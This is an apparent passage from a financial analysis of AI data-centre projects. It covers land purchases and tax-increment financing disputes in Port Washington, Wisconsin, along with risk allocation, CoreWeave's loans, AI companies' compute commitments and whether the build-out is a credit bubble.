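Vantage began recording purchases that summer. By the start of July, it had bought about 618 acres for $18.7 million, Duran (2025) reported in *Denver-based data center company buys swaths of land in Port Washington*. Later that month, the total was 980 acres in 43 parcels for $53.9 million, according to Ziehm in *Data center land buy-up tops 980 acres for $53.9M*. Wisconsin Watch found from county property records that developers have now spent at least $125 million on at least 1,500 acres.

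The average price rose from about $30,000 an acre for the first 618 acres to about $97,000 for the next 362. Owners who held out may have received more, but deeds show when sales closed, which may be long after the owners agreed to the price. Houses also distort the average. Three owners together received $7.6 million for 13 acres.

Individual sales are easier to compare. The table combines figures from Wisconsin Watch with one sale reported by BizTimes.

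| Property | Price | Price per acre | Multiple of official value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vacant acres | $217,000 | $11,000 | 27 |
| Ryan Nowak's 65 acres | $1.75 million | $27,000 | About 4 |
| A neighbour's home and 65 acres | $3.44 million | $53,000 | Nearly 8 |
| 173 acres of farmland | $10.2 million | $59,000 | 17 |
| Curtiss Smith's four acres | $895,000 | $224,000 | 3.5 |
| A couple's home on five acres | $2.13 million | $426,000 | 7 |
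| A group home for adults | $6.5 million | Not reported | 20 |

The multiples are a poor guide to how well each owner did. The 20 vacant acres sold for the lowest price per acre but have the highest multiple, because their official value was only $8,000. The 173 acres had an official value of $590,000, or $3,400 an acre, less than half the average for Wisconsin cropland. The family received 17 times the official value, but between seven and eight times that average. The group home's deal also involved relocating the facility, so it is hard to compare with the other sales.

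The two 65-acre properties on Lake Drive are the best evidence that owners with similar land received very different prices. Both had official values of about $440,000, but one sold for nearly twice as much as the other. Nowak, who received the lower price, signed papers before hiring a lawyer and said the papers prevented any discussion of offers with the neighbours. Nowak now owns 1.5 acres about ten miles north of the city and regrets the sale.

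Smith, a crane operator, also negotiated alone. The developer's agent offered about three times the property's value, and the sale closed in August 2025. Smith later heard what other people had received and wondered, "Why did I sign so early, you know?" At the same multiple of property value as the home on five acres, Smith would have received about $1.8 million, twice the actual price. But the records do not show when most owners signed, so better advice or a better location could explain these gaps just as well as waiting longer to sign.

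Holding out for a higher price did not always help landowners. By summer 2025 Vantage had bought 1,633 acres, and a county official said that some owners had not sold, according to Benson's *Data center land purchases total 1,633 acres so far*. Vantage then planned its buildings on land it already controlled, so it could build without buying from any owners who were still holding out.

### What the reported $200 million bought

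Pascus cites a New York Times report that Cloverleaf sold Vantage a 1,900-acre site with 1.3 gigawatts of power for $200 million. But by the time Vantage had bought nearly 1,000 acres, state records listed only private landowners as sellers, so Cloverleaf seems to have sold land it did not own.

The city's contract with Vantage largely explains this. The City of Port Washington's *Development Agreement* (2025) identifies Red Granite DevCo as Cloverleaf and calls it Vantage's "predecessor in interest", meaning that Red Granite's rights passed to Vantage. BizTimes adds that Cloverleaf had secured contracts for land and power, as well as the zoning and annexation agreements. Cloverleaf therefore almost certainly transferred its contracts to Vantage, which then used them to buy each farm from its owner. The transfer also suited Cloverleaf's finances, because buying the land would have used more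 than 40% of the $300 million it had raised.

The payment must have covered the power arrangements, because a buyer would pay little for options on farmland without them. It is less clear whether the $200 million also includes what Vantage paid the landowners, and the results differ greatly depending on whether it does.

| | $200 million includes the land | $200 million was paid on top |
|---|---|---|
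| Landowners received | $125 million | $125 million |
| Cloverleaf received | $75 million | $200 million |
| Vantage paid in total | $200 million | $325 million |
| Per acre, for 1,640 acres | $122,000 | $198,000 |
| Per megawatt, for 1,300 megawatts | $154,000 | $250,000 |
| Share of the $15 billion project | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The evidence does not settle which column is right. Read literally, the report supports the second, since a seller's price normally means what the seller receives. But a journalist describing the whole transaction could easily have used Vantage's total cost, which also fits the description of a "site" sold with its power.

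The answer determines who gained most from the change of use. In the first case landowners received five-eighths of the money, and in the second Cloverleaf received more than three-fifths. Reselling also looks less attractive as a business in the first case, because the break-even success rate in the earlier example would rise from 1.5% of sites to 4% if each sale brought in $75 million instead of $200 million.

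Land and power rights are a small part of Vantage's $15 billion budget in both cases. For 1,300 megawatts, that budget is about $11.5 million a megawatt, roughly the price of a data centre without chips. If the chips cost another $30 billion, $200 million for land and power rights would be about 0.4% of the total.

### From $8 billion to $15 billion

The city council approved the development agreement on August 19, 2025. Vantage promised to invest at least $8 billion in four data centres with 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, according to the City of Port Washington's *Port Washington Common Council Approves Development Agreement for New Data Center Campus* (2025). The city's plan commission approved the design nine days later.

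On October 22 Vantage Data Centers (2025) announced that the campus was for OpenAI and Oracle and would cost more than $15 billion. The campus is part of Stargate, the two companies' programme of very large data centres. The $8 billion in the agreement is a minimum, so the plans may not have grown in those two months. Vantage could spend little more than half of what it has announced and still meet its promise to the city.

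The four buildings and their grounds take up 672 acres, about 41% of Vantage's land. Permanent development will cover only about 500 of those acres, according to the City of Port Washington's *Port Washington Plan Commission Approves Vantage Data Center Design* (2025). The campus will have almost two megawatts for each of the 672 acres, twice the power density of the hypothetical campus in earlier examples.

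Baxtel's directory page *Vantage* reports that the company owns about 972 more acres to the north and has no current plans for data centres there. At the average price landowners received, that land cost about $74 million. Assuming an 8% annual cost of capital, holding it costs about $6 million a year before property tax. That is a low price for the option to expand beside a working campus without negotiating with dozens of owners again. But Vantage would need another large electricity commitment, because the first four buildings use all of the 1.3 gigawatts.

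Ground News' *Port Washington land sold to data center developer for $9.3 million* describes a later purchase by Vantage of about 121 acres, at roughly $77,000 an acre.

### The city's case for the tax district

The campus needs larger water and sewage plants, new pipes, power infrastructure and a water tower, at an estimated cost of $175 million. Vantage pays for these upfront, and the city repays it from the new property tax revenue from the campus through a tax increment financing district. The district closes when Vantage has recovered its costs or after 20 years, whichever comes first.

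The city argues that this protects residents, because Vantage provides the money and the city has not had to borrow it. The city also says many of the improvements meet needs it would have had to address anyway. The arrangement does not cover tax on the land itself. In the city's example, land worth $120 million would bring in about $650,000 a year from 2027 and cut the tax on a $350,000 home by $170. Once the district closes, the city expects millions of dollars a year from the buildings.

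Wisconsin also changed its law to allow the district. Cities can normally place no more than 12% of their property value in such districts, and this campus alone would have exceeded that limit. The change exempted the data-centre districts in Port Washington and Beaver Dam from the limit, so Port Washington can still create districts for other projects.

### The $458.6 million claim

A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors, challenged the district in court. Its *Amended Complaint* (2026) says the district would give Vantage more than $458.6 million over 18 years, including over $187 million of interest at 7%, and calls this "a gift of public tax funds".

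Interest explains much, but not all, of the gap between that figure and the city's $175 million. Repaying $175 million in equal yearly amounts over 18 years at 7% would cost about $313 million. Without interest, the group's total is still about $271 million. The complaint also alleges that Vantage can claim other costs that are ineligible, which may account for the rest.

If Vantage received the $458.6 million in equal yearly amounts, the payments would be worth about $256 million today at a discount rate of 7%. Interest at a fair rate would only compensate Vantage for waiting for its money and for the risk that the campus produces too little tax to repay it in full.

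Whether 7% is fair depends on that risk. If the city had borrowed the $175 million itself at an illustrative 4%, it would have repaid about $249 million, or $64 million less than at 7%. But it would have owed that money even if Vantage had abandoned the project. The city is in effect paying the extra interest to leave the risk with Vantage, and a city of 13,000 people has good reason to pay something for that.

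The group's better argument is that Vantage did not need the money. Under Wisconsin's "but for" test, a review board must consider whether a development would happen without the district. The city said in its plan that it could not pay for the work itself and that Vantage was considering other sites. The group answers that a developer able to advance the full cost does not need a subsidy, and that the city could have charged the property owners who benefit.

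The timing partly supports the group. Vantage had bought most of its land by July 2025, four months before the council and the review board approved the district. However, the council had met to discuss such districts on June 10, the day before the announcement that named Vantage, so the company may have bought the land expecting to be repaid.

The figures also suggest that Vantage would probably have come without the $175 million for infrastructure, which is 1.2% of the project's cost. At the rates in CleanSpark's Georgia lease, 1,300 megawatts would earn $150 million to $200 million a month, so moving to a site that opened even two months later would have lost Vantage more revenue than the infrastructure cost. If Vantage had come without that money, residents would have received the tax from the buildings years earlier, but the city could still have struggled to make Vantage pay for improvements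 that serve the whole community, such as the larger treatment plants.

The complaint also argued that a data centre is not the industrial use this type of district requires, and that nearby homes had lost value. Amanda Mueller listed a house near the site in August 2025, and two buyers withdrew their offers after learning about the project. Her broker then suggested lowering the price by $72,000. One house cannot show how the campus affects prices generally, but the tax district offers nothing to owners in that position.

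### The courts, the vote and the building work

Judge Adam Gerol dismissed the lawsuit in September 2026. According to *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy* (Schulz, 2026), a proposed order would bar the group from filing the same claim again, but the court had not signed it when the article appeared. The group said it might complain to the state's revenue department and ask legislators for an audit.

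Opponents had more success at the ballot box on April 7, 2026, when about two-thirds of voters approved an ordinance that requires a public vote on future tax districts with costs or a starting value of at least $10 million. Business groups sued to block it, and the city had doubts about whether it was legal. A judge upheld the ordinance on October 19 (Miston, 2026, *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*).

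The ordinance leaves Vantage's district in place. It may also give voters little control over an expansion, because the district already covers 1,674 acres, including most or all of the empty land to the north. The ordinance matters more to the next developer, which cannot count on a council vote alone to get its infrastructure costs repaid.

In a separate case, a judge ruled in November that the city had broken the state's open records law in handling a request for documents about the project (Calvi, 2026, *Port Washington data center*). Gaul (2026) reported on December 3 in *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns* that the court had awarded damages to the neighbour who sued. The environmental group Sierra Club has also sued, arguing that the project needs a fuller environmental review (The Daily Cardinal, 2026, *Sierra Club challenges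 environmental review for proposed Wisconsin AI data center*). The Sierra Club case matters more to lenders than the records ruling because a new review could delay the work.

None of these disputes has stopped construction. Vantage had already borrowed for the campus through the $38 billion loan package that also finances the Frontier project in Texas. Residents toured the site for the first time in September 2026 (Campos, 2026, *Port Washington residents get first look inside Wisconsin's $15-billion Vantage data center*). Vantage expects to need more than 4,000 construction workers at the peak, and the city expects the work to finish in 2028.

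The city also expects Vantage and Oracle to create more than 1,000 long-term jobs, over three times as many as Meta expects at its $10 billion campus in Indiana. The estimate looks high even for a larger project, and the group says in its complaint that the city's agreement does not guarantee the kind of long-term employment the law requires.

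## Who loses if a project fails or demand falls

A failed data-centre project can cost its backers a few million dollars or more than a billion, depending on how much they have built by then. The table shows what each party can lose in four kinds of failure.

| Party | Power never arrives | Permit refused | Tenant stops paying | Tenant leaves when the lease ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The sale, if the land is still under option | The same | Nothing after a sale | Nothing after a sale |
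| Site developer | Option payments, studies, forfeited deposits | The same | Nothing after a sale | Nothing after a sale |
| Owners of the project company | All their equity, if building has begun | Little, if they waited for approval | The first loss | Most of the loss |
| Lenders | Much of the loan, if the tenant can leave | Little, if they waited for approval | Whatever a new tenant's rent does not cover | Any debt that outlasts the lease |
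| Guarantor | Depends on whether its promise covers construction | The same | Unpaid rent, up to any limit | Nothing, unless it guaranteed the building's value |
| Local government | Expected tax, and any roads it paid for | The same | Some tax, as the building loses value | The same |
| Electricity customers | Unused grid works | The same | Equipment costs that deposits and guarantees do not cover | Equipment that outlasts the power contract |

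### Power that never arrives

If the utility refuses to supply power while the land is still under option, the site developer loses little. In the earlier three-year example, it loses at most $4.5 million, plus any deposit it cannot recover.

The loss is far larger once construction is under way. Suppose the owners of the 175-megawatt project have spent the full $1.9 billion, including a $1.5 billion loan, when they learn that the site will get no electricity. The tenant uses its right to leave, and the land, building and equipment sell for $570 million, 30% of what they cost. The owners lose their entire $400 million and the lenders lose $930 million.

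Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle has leased, faces a power delay but may still open on time in 2028. The campus is due to run on gas fuel cells, and problems with route permits have delayed its gas pipeline from September 2026 to February 2027, according to 凤凰网's *机房紧缺，资本反而开始“挑剔”数据中心？* (2026). Oracle has sent a force majeure notice to the developer, a subsidiary of Blue Owl.

The notice apparently does not release Oracle from the lease. An unnamed source quoted in Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) said that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances and must secure the power and pay the debt costs. The notice does give Oracle the right to pay a lower, development-stage rent for longer. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, on which it earns 9% a year during development and expects about 11%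 after completion. A year's delay would reduce Blue Owl's income for that year from about $330 million to $270 million, but it would still collect the higher rent for the full term afterwards.

Oracle would lose much more. At an illustrative rate of 6.5%, interest on the full $18 billion loan would be about $1.2 billion a year, which Oracle would owe for a campus it could not use. If the source is right, the lenders are relying more on Oracle's credit than on the pipeline. But the contract isn't public, and 凤凰网 reports that it is unsettled who pays during a delay.

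### A refused permit

Lenders avoid most losses from refused permits by waiting for approval before they advance money. The cost of a refusal therefore falls mainly on site developers and on landowners who wanted to sell, as it did in Greenleaf, Wisconsin.

Project Jupiter shows why waiting doesn't remove the risk. The banks agreed to lend before the pipeline had all its route permits. According to 凤凰网, opponents are also challenging the air permit for the campus's power plant, but not the permission for the data centre itself. Builders can therefore finish the data halls while the dispute over the power plant continues, and each month of work puts more money at risk.

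A state can also stop permits for many projects at once. On September 21, 2026, the governor of Texas told the state's environmental commission to pause permits for data centres until reviews of the grid and water supply were complete. This added to the August pause in new grid connections.

### A tenant that stops paying

At the earlier coverage ratio of 1.3, net income can fall by 23% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3) and still cover the debt payments. This margin protects lenders from higher running costs or a small cut in rent. It does little if a sole tenant fails, because all the income stops. A campus with four equal tenants would lose 25% of its income if one failed, which is also more than the margin covers. A campus with ten equal tenants could lose two and still pay its lenders.

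The new tenant's rent then determines how much the lenders lose. In the earlier example, the 175-megawatt project refinanced with a 20-year loan of $2.4 billion at 7%. Suppose the tenant fails after five years, when the project still owes $2.1 billion. The building stands empty for a year, and then a new tenant brings in $180 million a year, 60% of the old income, for the remaining 14 years. Discounted at 7%, that income is worth about $1.5 billion, so the lenders lose about $0.6 billion, or 30% of what they were owed.

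The owners would lose the building but would still have made money, because they put in $0.4 billion and took out $0.9 billion when they refinanced. A large refinancing therefore moves much of the risk of a later failure from the developer to insurers and pension funds.

A landlord may not recover much by suing a bankrupt tenant, because US law limits the landlord's claim for the rest of the lease to between one and three years' rent, depending on how long the lease had left. A solvent guarantor normally still owes everything it promised, which is why lenders highly value a hyperscaler's guarantee of a neocloud's lease.

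In most states, unpaid property tax ranks ahead of the mortgage, so the county collects before the lenders do. But an empty building is worth less, so the tax falls at the next valuation. How much other electricity customers lose depends on the utility's contract. If the project company cannot pay a minimum charge like Ohio's, the utility can draw only on the deposit and any guarantee before it asks other customers for the money.

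### A tenant that leaves when the lease ends

If a tenant leaves after its rent has repaid the loan, the lenders lose nothing, and the owners have a building without debt or income. Lenders are at risk only when the debt lasts longer than the lease. Meta's four-year leases in Louisiana are an extreme example, so investors wanted Meta to guarantee the campus's value.

Electricity customers may be more exposed than lenders, because power plants last longer than most data-centre contracts. Meta's agreement with Entergy in Louisiana lasts only 15 years. If a utility spends $3 billion on plants and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, it still has $1.5 billion to recover after 15. Its other customers would have to pay that unless the data centre kept buying power or another large user replaced it.

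Local governments can have a similar problem. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, while Port Washington's tax district can last for 20. If Oracle left after a 15-year lease and the district lasted the full 20 years, the city could lose the campus's tenant before it received any of the tax on the buildings for general use.

### How hard is it to find another tenant?

Few companies need hundreds of megawatts in one place, and a large rural campus has little use except as a data centre. Even as a data centre, a remote site has fewer possible uses than one near a city, because distance matters less for training AI models than for services that must respond quickly. The first tenant also takes its chips when it leaves, but the cooling and electrical equipment designed for them stays. If a new tenant's chips needed a refit costing $3 million a megawatt, the owner of the 175-megawatt building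 would have to spend $525 million, nearly two years of the building's original income.

The counter-argument is that another tenant will pay for the power connection, even if it doesn't value the building, because a new connection would take years. There is good evidence for this. Bitcoin miners have leased their sites to AI companies. One such miner, TeraWulf, owns a Kentucky campus where Anthropic has a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, found a buyer in Microsoft after most of Foxconn's factory project failed. Louisiana, by contrast, spent nearly two decades looking for a large user for Franklin Farms.

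Data-centre space is also very scarce at present. Vacancy in North America's eight main markets was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and tenants had already signed for more than 80% of the capacity under construction, according to figures from the property company CBRE reported by 凤凰网. But those markets are mostly around large cities, and none of these cases shows what a rural connection is worth when demand is weak. An owner should be able to replace a bankrupt tenant while that tenant's competitors are growing. If the competitors are cutting back too, the queue for new connections will shorten, and the owner may have to pay the utility's minimum charge without a tenant to use the power.

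### CoreWeave's five-year loan on three-year contracts

When the neocloud CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion against chips in August 2026, it openly took on the risk that its customer contracts would end before the debt was repaid. The loan lasts about five years, while the contracts backing it average about three (CoreWeave, 2026). Its earlier loans of this type relied on contracts that lasted as long as the debt. When the contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or rent the chips to other customers, subject to conditions in the credit agreement.

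CoreWeave says the gap shows lenders' confidence in long-term demand for its chips. It also expects higher profits, because customers often pay more for shorter contracts. The extra income could reduce the risk if the company used it to repay the debt early.

CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan is safe only if the chips keep earning enough to cover the payments. The interest rate is 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, the overnight benchmark, so it would be 9% if SOFR were 3.5%. At that rate, five equal yearly payments would be about $670 million each. The agreement also requires a coverage ratio (income divided by loan payments) of at least 1.35, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), so the chips would need to earn about $900 million a year. If the income chips could earn on new contracts fell by 20% a year, it would be about $460 million a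 year after three years. That is $210 million less than the yearly loan payments, with $1.2 billion still to repay.

CoreWeave's parent company would then have to pay, because it guarantees the debt. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines seven CoreWeave loan agreements and finds that the parent fully guarantees five, partly guarantees one and does not guarantee the other. A general fall in prices could therefore lead to several claims on the parent at once. The parent also has other debts to repay soon. The principal that CoreWeave owes in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion in the third quarter.

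The company expects to collect about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, which should help. But customers who pay in advance will pay less later, when some of the loans will still be outstanding.

Global Data Center Hub treats the loan's interest rate as a market price for the two-year gap. A $3.1 billion CoreWeave loan in May had the same credit ratings but an interest rate one percentage point lower. The two-year gap probably explains part of that difference, which comes to $26 million a year on the full August loan. But CoreWeave's debt also rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so lenders might have demanded a higher rate on any CoreWeave loan that August.

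### Dependence on a few AI companies

Many of these seemingly separate loans depend on the same few companies. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the main amounts.

| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
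| Due by the end of 2030, including the above | $447.5 billion |
| Subject to unmet conditions or rights to terminate | $213.8 billion |
| Minimum owed to Google | $121.3 billion |
| Minimum owed to Amazon | $110 billion |

These are promises to buy services and rent space over many years, not debts due today. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, so the next year's payments about equal a year of revenue at that rate. Growth would make them easier to meet. Revenue grew 47% in the quarter, and even 15% growth a quarter would bring in about $97 billion over the next year. But the company also has to pay its staff and other costs, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is making an operating loss again.

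The conditions on the $213.8 billion make some of these deals circular. Several depend on Anthropic's suppliers raising enough money to build, while the suppliers' lenders want a firm contract with Anthropic before they lend. If lenders become more cautious, a supplier may fail to raise the money and lose the contract too. Other agreements are easy to end. Cape Fear Advisors describes one in which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so a lender could safely count on only about three months' payments, or $3.75 billion.

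Guarantees can spread the losses to companies that neither own nor use the data centres. One financing company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip maker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). That averages $60 billion a year, well above the $36 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2026, though its payments will probably start lower and rise. The contract's length is a larger problem. If a five-year contract and a 15-year lease start together, Oracle will still owe ten years of rent when OpenAI is free to leave. CoreWeave's gap between contract and lease lengths is only two years.

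In November 2026, after raising $20 billion in capital, Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It also said that its Abilene campus was nearly complete and that its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, had all its permits. This is good evidence that Oracle can build what it promised, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI can pay for it or who will use the campuses afterwards.

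SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, depends on OpenAI even more directly. 凤凰网 reports that SB Energy has signed contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of computing, all with businesses connected to SoftBank and OpenAI. None of it is operating, and only 0.8 gigawatts is under construction. The other eight gigawatts are for a single campus in Ohio, which OpenAI has leased for 20 years. Rent on each building starts only when it is finished and has power. SB Energy expects to spend $174 billion over about six years, so it will need outside money long before most of the rent begins.

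### How lenders behaved in autumn 2026

Lenders became more selective in the second half of 2026. *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) attributes this to local opposition and to doubts about whether data centres are a distinct asset class. Lenders in Asia were applying similar tests. Their decisions depended on the availability of electricity, readiness to build and the quality of tenants' commitments, according to *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026).

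A Norwegian project connected to Anthropic offers a comparison. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, interpret its high interest rates and credit-rating provision as signs that lenders are nervous. Such provisions often let lenders charge more or demand repayment if a rating falls. But investors still competed for some loans. *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports more than $8 billion in orders for a loan to buy chips for CoreWeave's contract with Meta.

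| Deal | Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $3.1 billion loan | May | Interest rate fell by 0.5 points during the sale | Global Data Center Hub |
| CoreWeave, $2.6 billion loan | August | Rate rose from an initial 4.25 to 4.5 points above SOFR to 5.5 | The Energy Mag |
| SB Energy, share listing | September | Company postponed its presentations to investors | 凤凰网 |
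| Accelevation, a data-centre equipment supplier, share listing | September | Shares sold for $18, below the planned $20 to $24 | 凤凰网 |
| Volta, $5 billion of debt in Norway | October | High interest rates and a credit-rating provision | DiMauro and Hoffman |
| CoreWeave, $4.3 billion loan | December | Orders for more than $8 billion | EconoTimes |

CoreWeave's three loans suggest that investors were choosing between contracts rather than abandoning the industry. They charged more when the customers' contracts were shorter than the loan, and four months later they offered almost twice as much as CoreWeave sought to borrow against its contract with Meta. But even a contract with Meta has limits. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *CoreWeave* that, under CoreWeave's published contracts, the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers.

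CoreWeave has also stopped issuing unsecured debt at the parent company, the most expensive part of the market. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in November that it did not intend to issue more through 2027 at current yields. This kind of debt had provided $14.5 billion earlier in the year. Banks were meanwhile trying to sell their shares of older data-centre loans at a discount. As a result, site developers can still borrow for a campus with a hyperscaler's lease and a firm power commitment, but will find it much harder if either is missing.

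### Is this a credit bubble?

People who disagree about whether AI is a bubble often mean different things by the word. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future income cannot justify. By that definition, an observer who calls the spending a bubble has to show that the rents will not repay it, not just that it is rising fast.

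The case for a credit bubble rests mainly on how quickly the debt has grown and how few companies it depends on. The Federal Reserve's figures and the near-doubling of technology companies' future leases in 2026, both described earlier, are evidence of the rapid growth. This evidence shows that a fall in demand would do widespread damage, but not whether demand will fall.

People who think the build-out is sound can point to low vacancy, signed leases and AI companies' fast-growing revenue. Wang and Chen also cite Nvidia, which earned $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter. But that revenue is money that data-centre owners and their tenants have spent on chips. It shows that the boom is large, but it doesn't show that anyone will earn the money back. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence because it comes from customers who use AI.

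A third view is that the data centres are useful but their financing is fragile. Wang and Chen come close to this view, concluding that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places, including speculative data-centre projects. The evidence on individual loans fits this third view best. CoreWeave's chips and Oracle's campuses may stay in use for years, but both companies have to find new customers before their obligations end. A brief fall in demand at the wrong time could cause a default even if demand later recovered.

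The usual historical comparison is with the fibre-optic cables that American telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. The companies borrowed heavily, expecting internet traffic to grow faster than it did. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and much of the fibre lay unused for years. The internet did grow, and later owners used the fibre, but many of the original investors had already lost their money.

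Unlike that fibre, most data centres have a tenant before construction starts. This is real protection when the tenant is Microsoft, but it is weaker when the rent depends on OpenAI raising money every year. Telecoms companies also had signed contracts with customers that later failed. Better chips could create a surplus of data centres by letting each megawatt do more computing, just as new equipment created a surplus of fibre by letting each fibre carry far more data. If demand for computing grows more slowly than the chips improve, tenants will need fewer megawatts than they have leased.

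Like the fibre, the land, the building and the power connection can sit unused until a new user takes them over. The comparison is least reassuring about the chips, which account for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre and could be obsolete by the time demand recovers.
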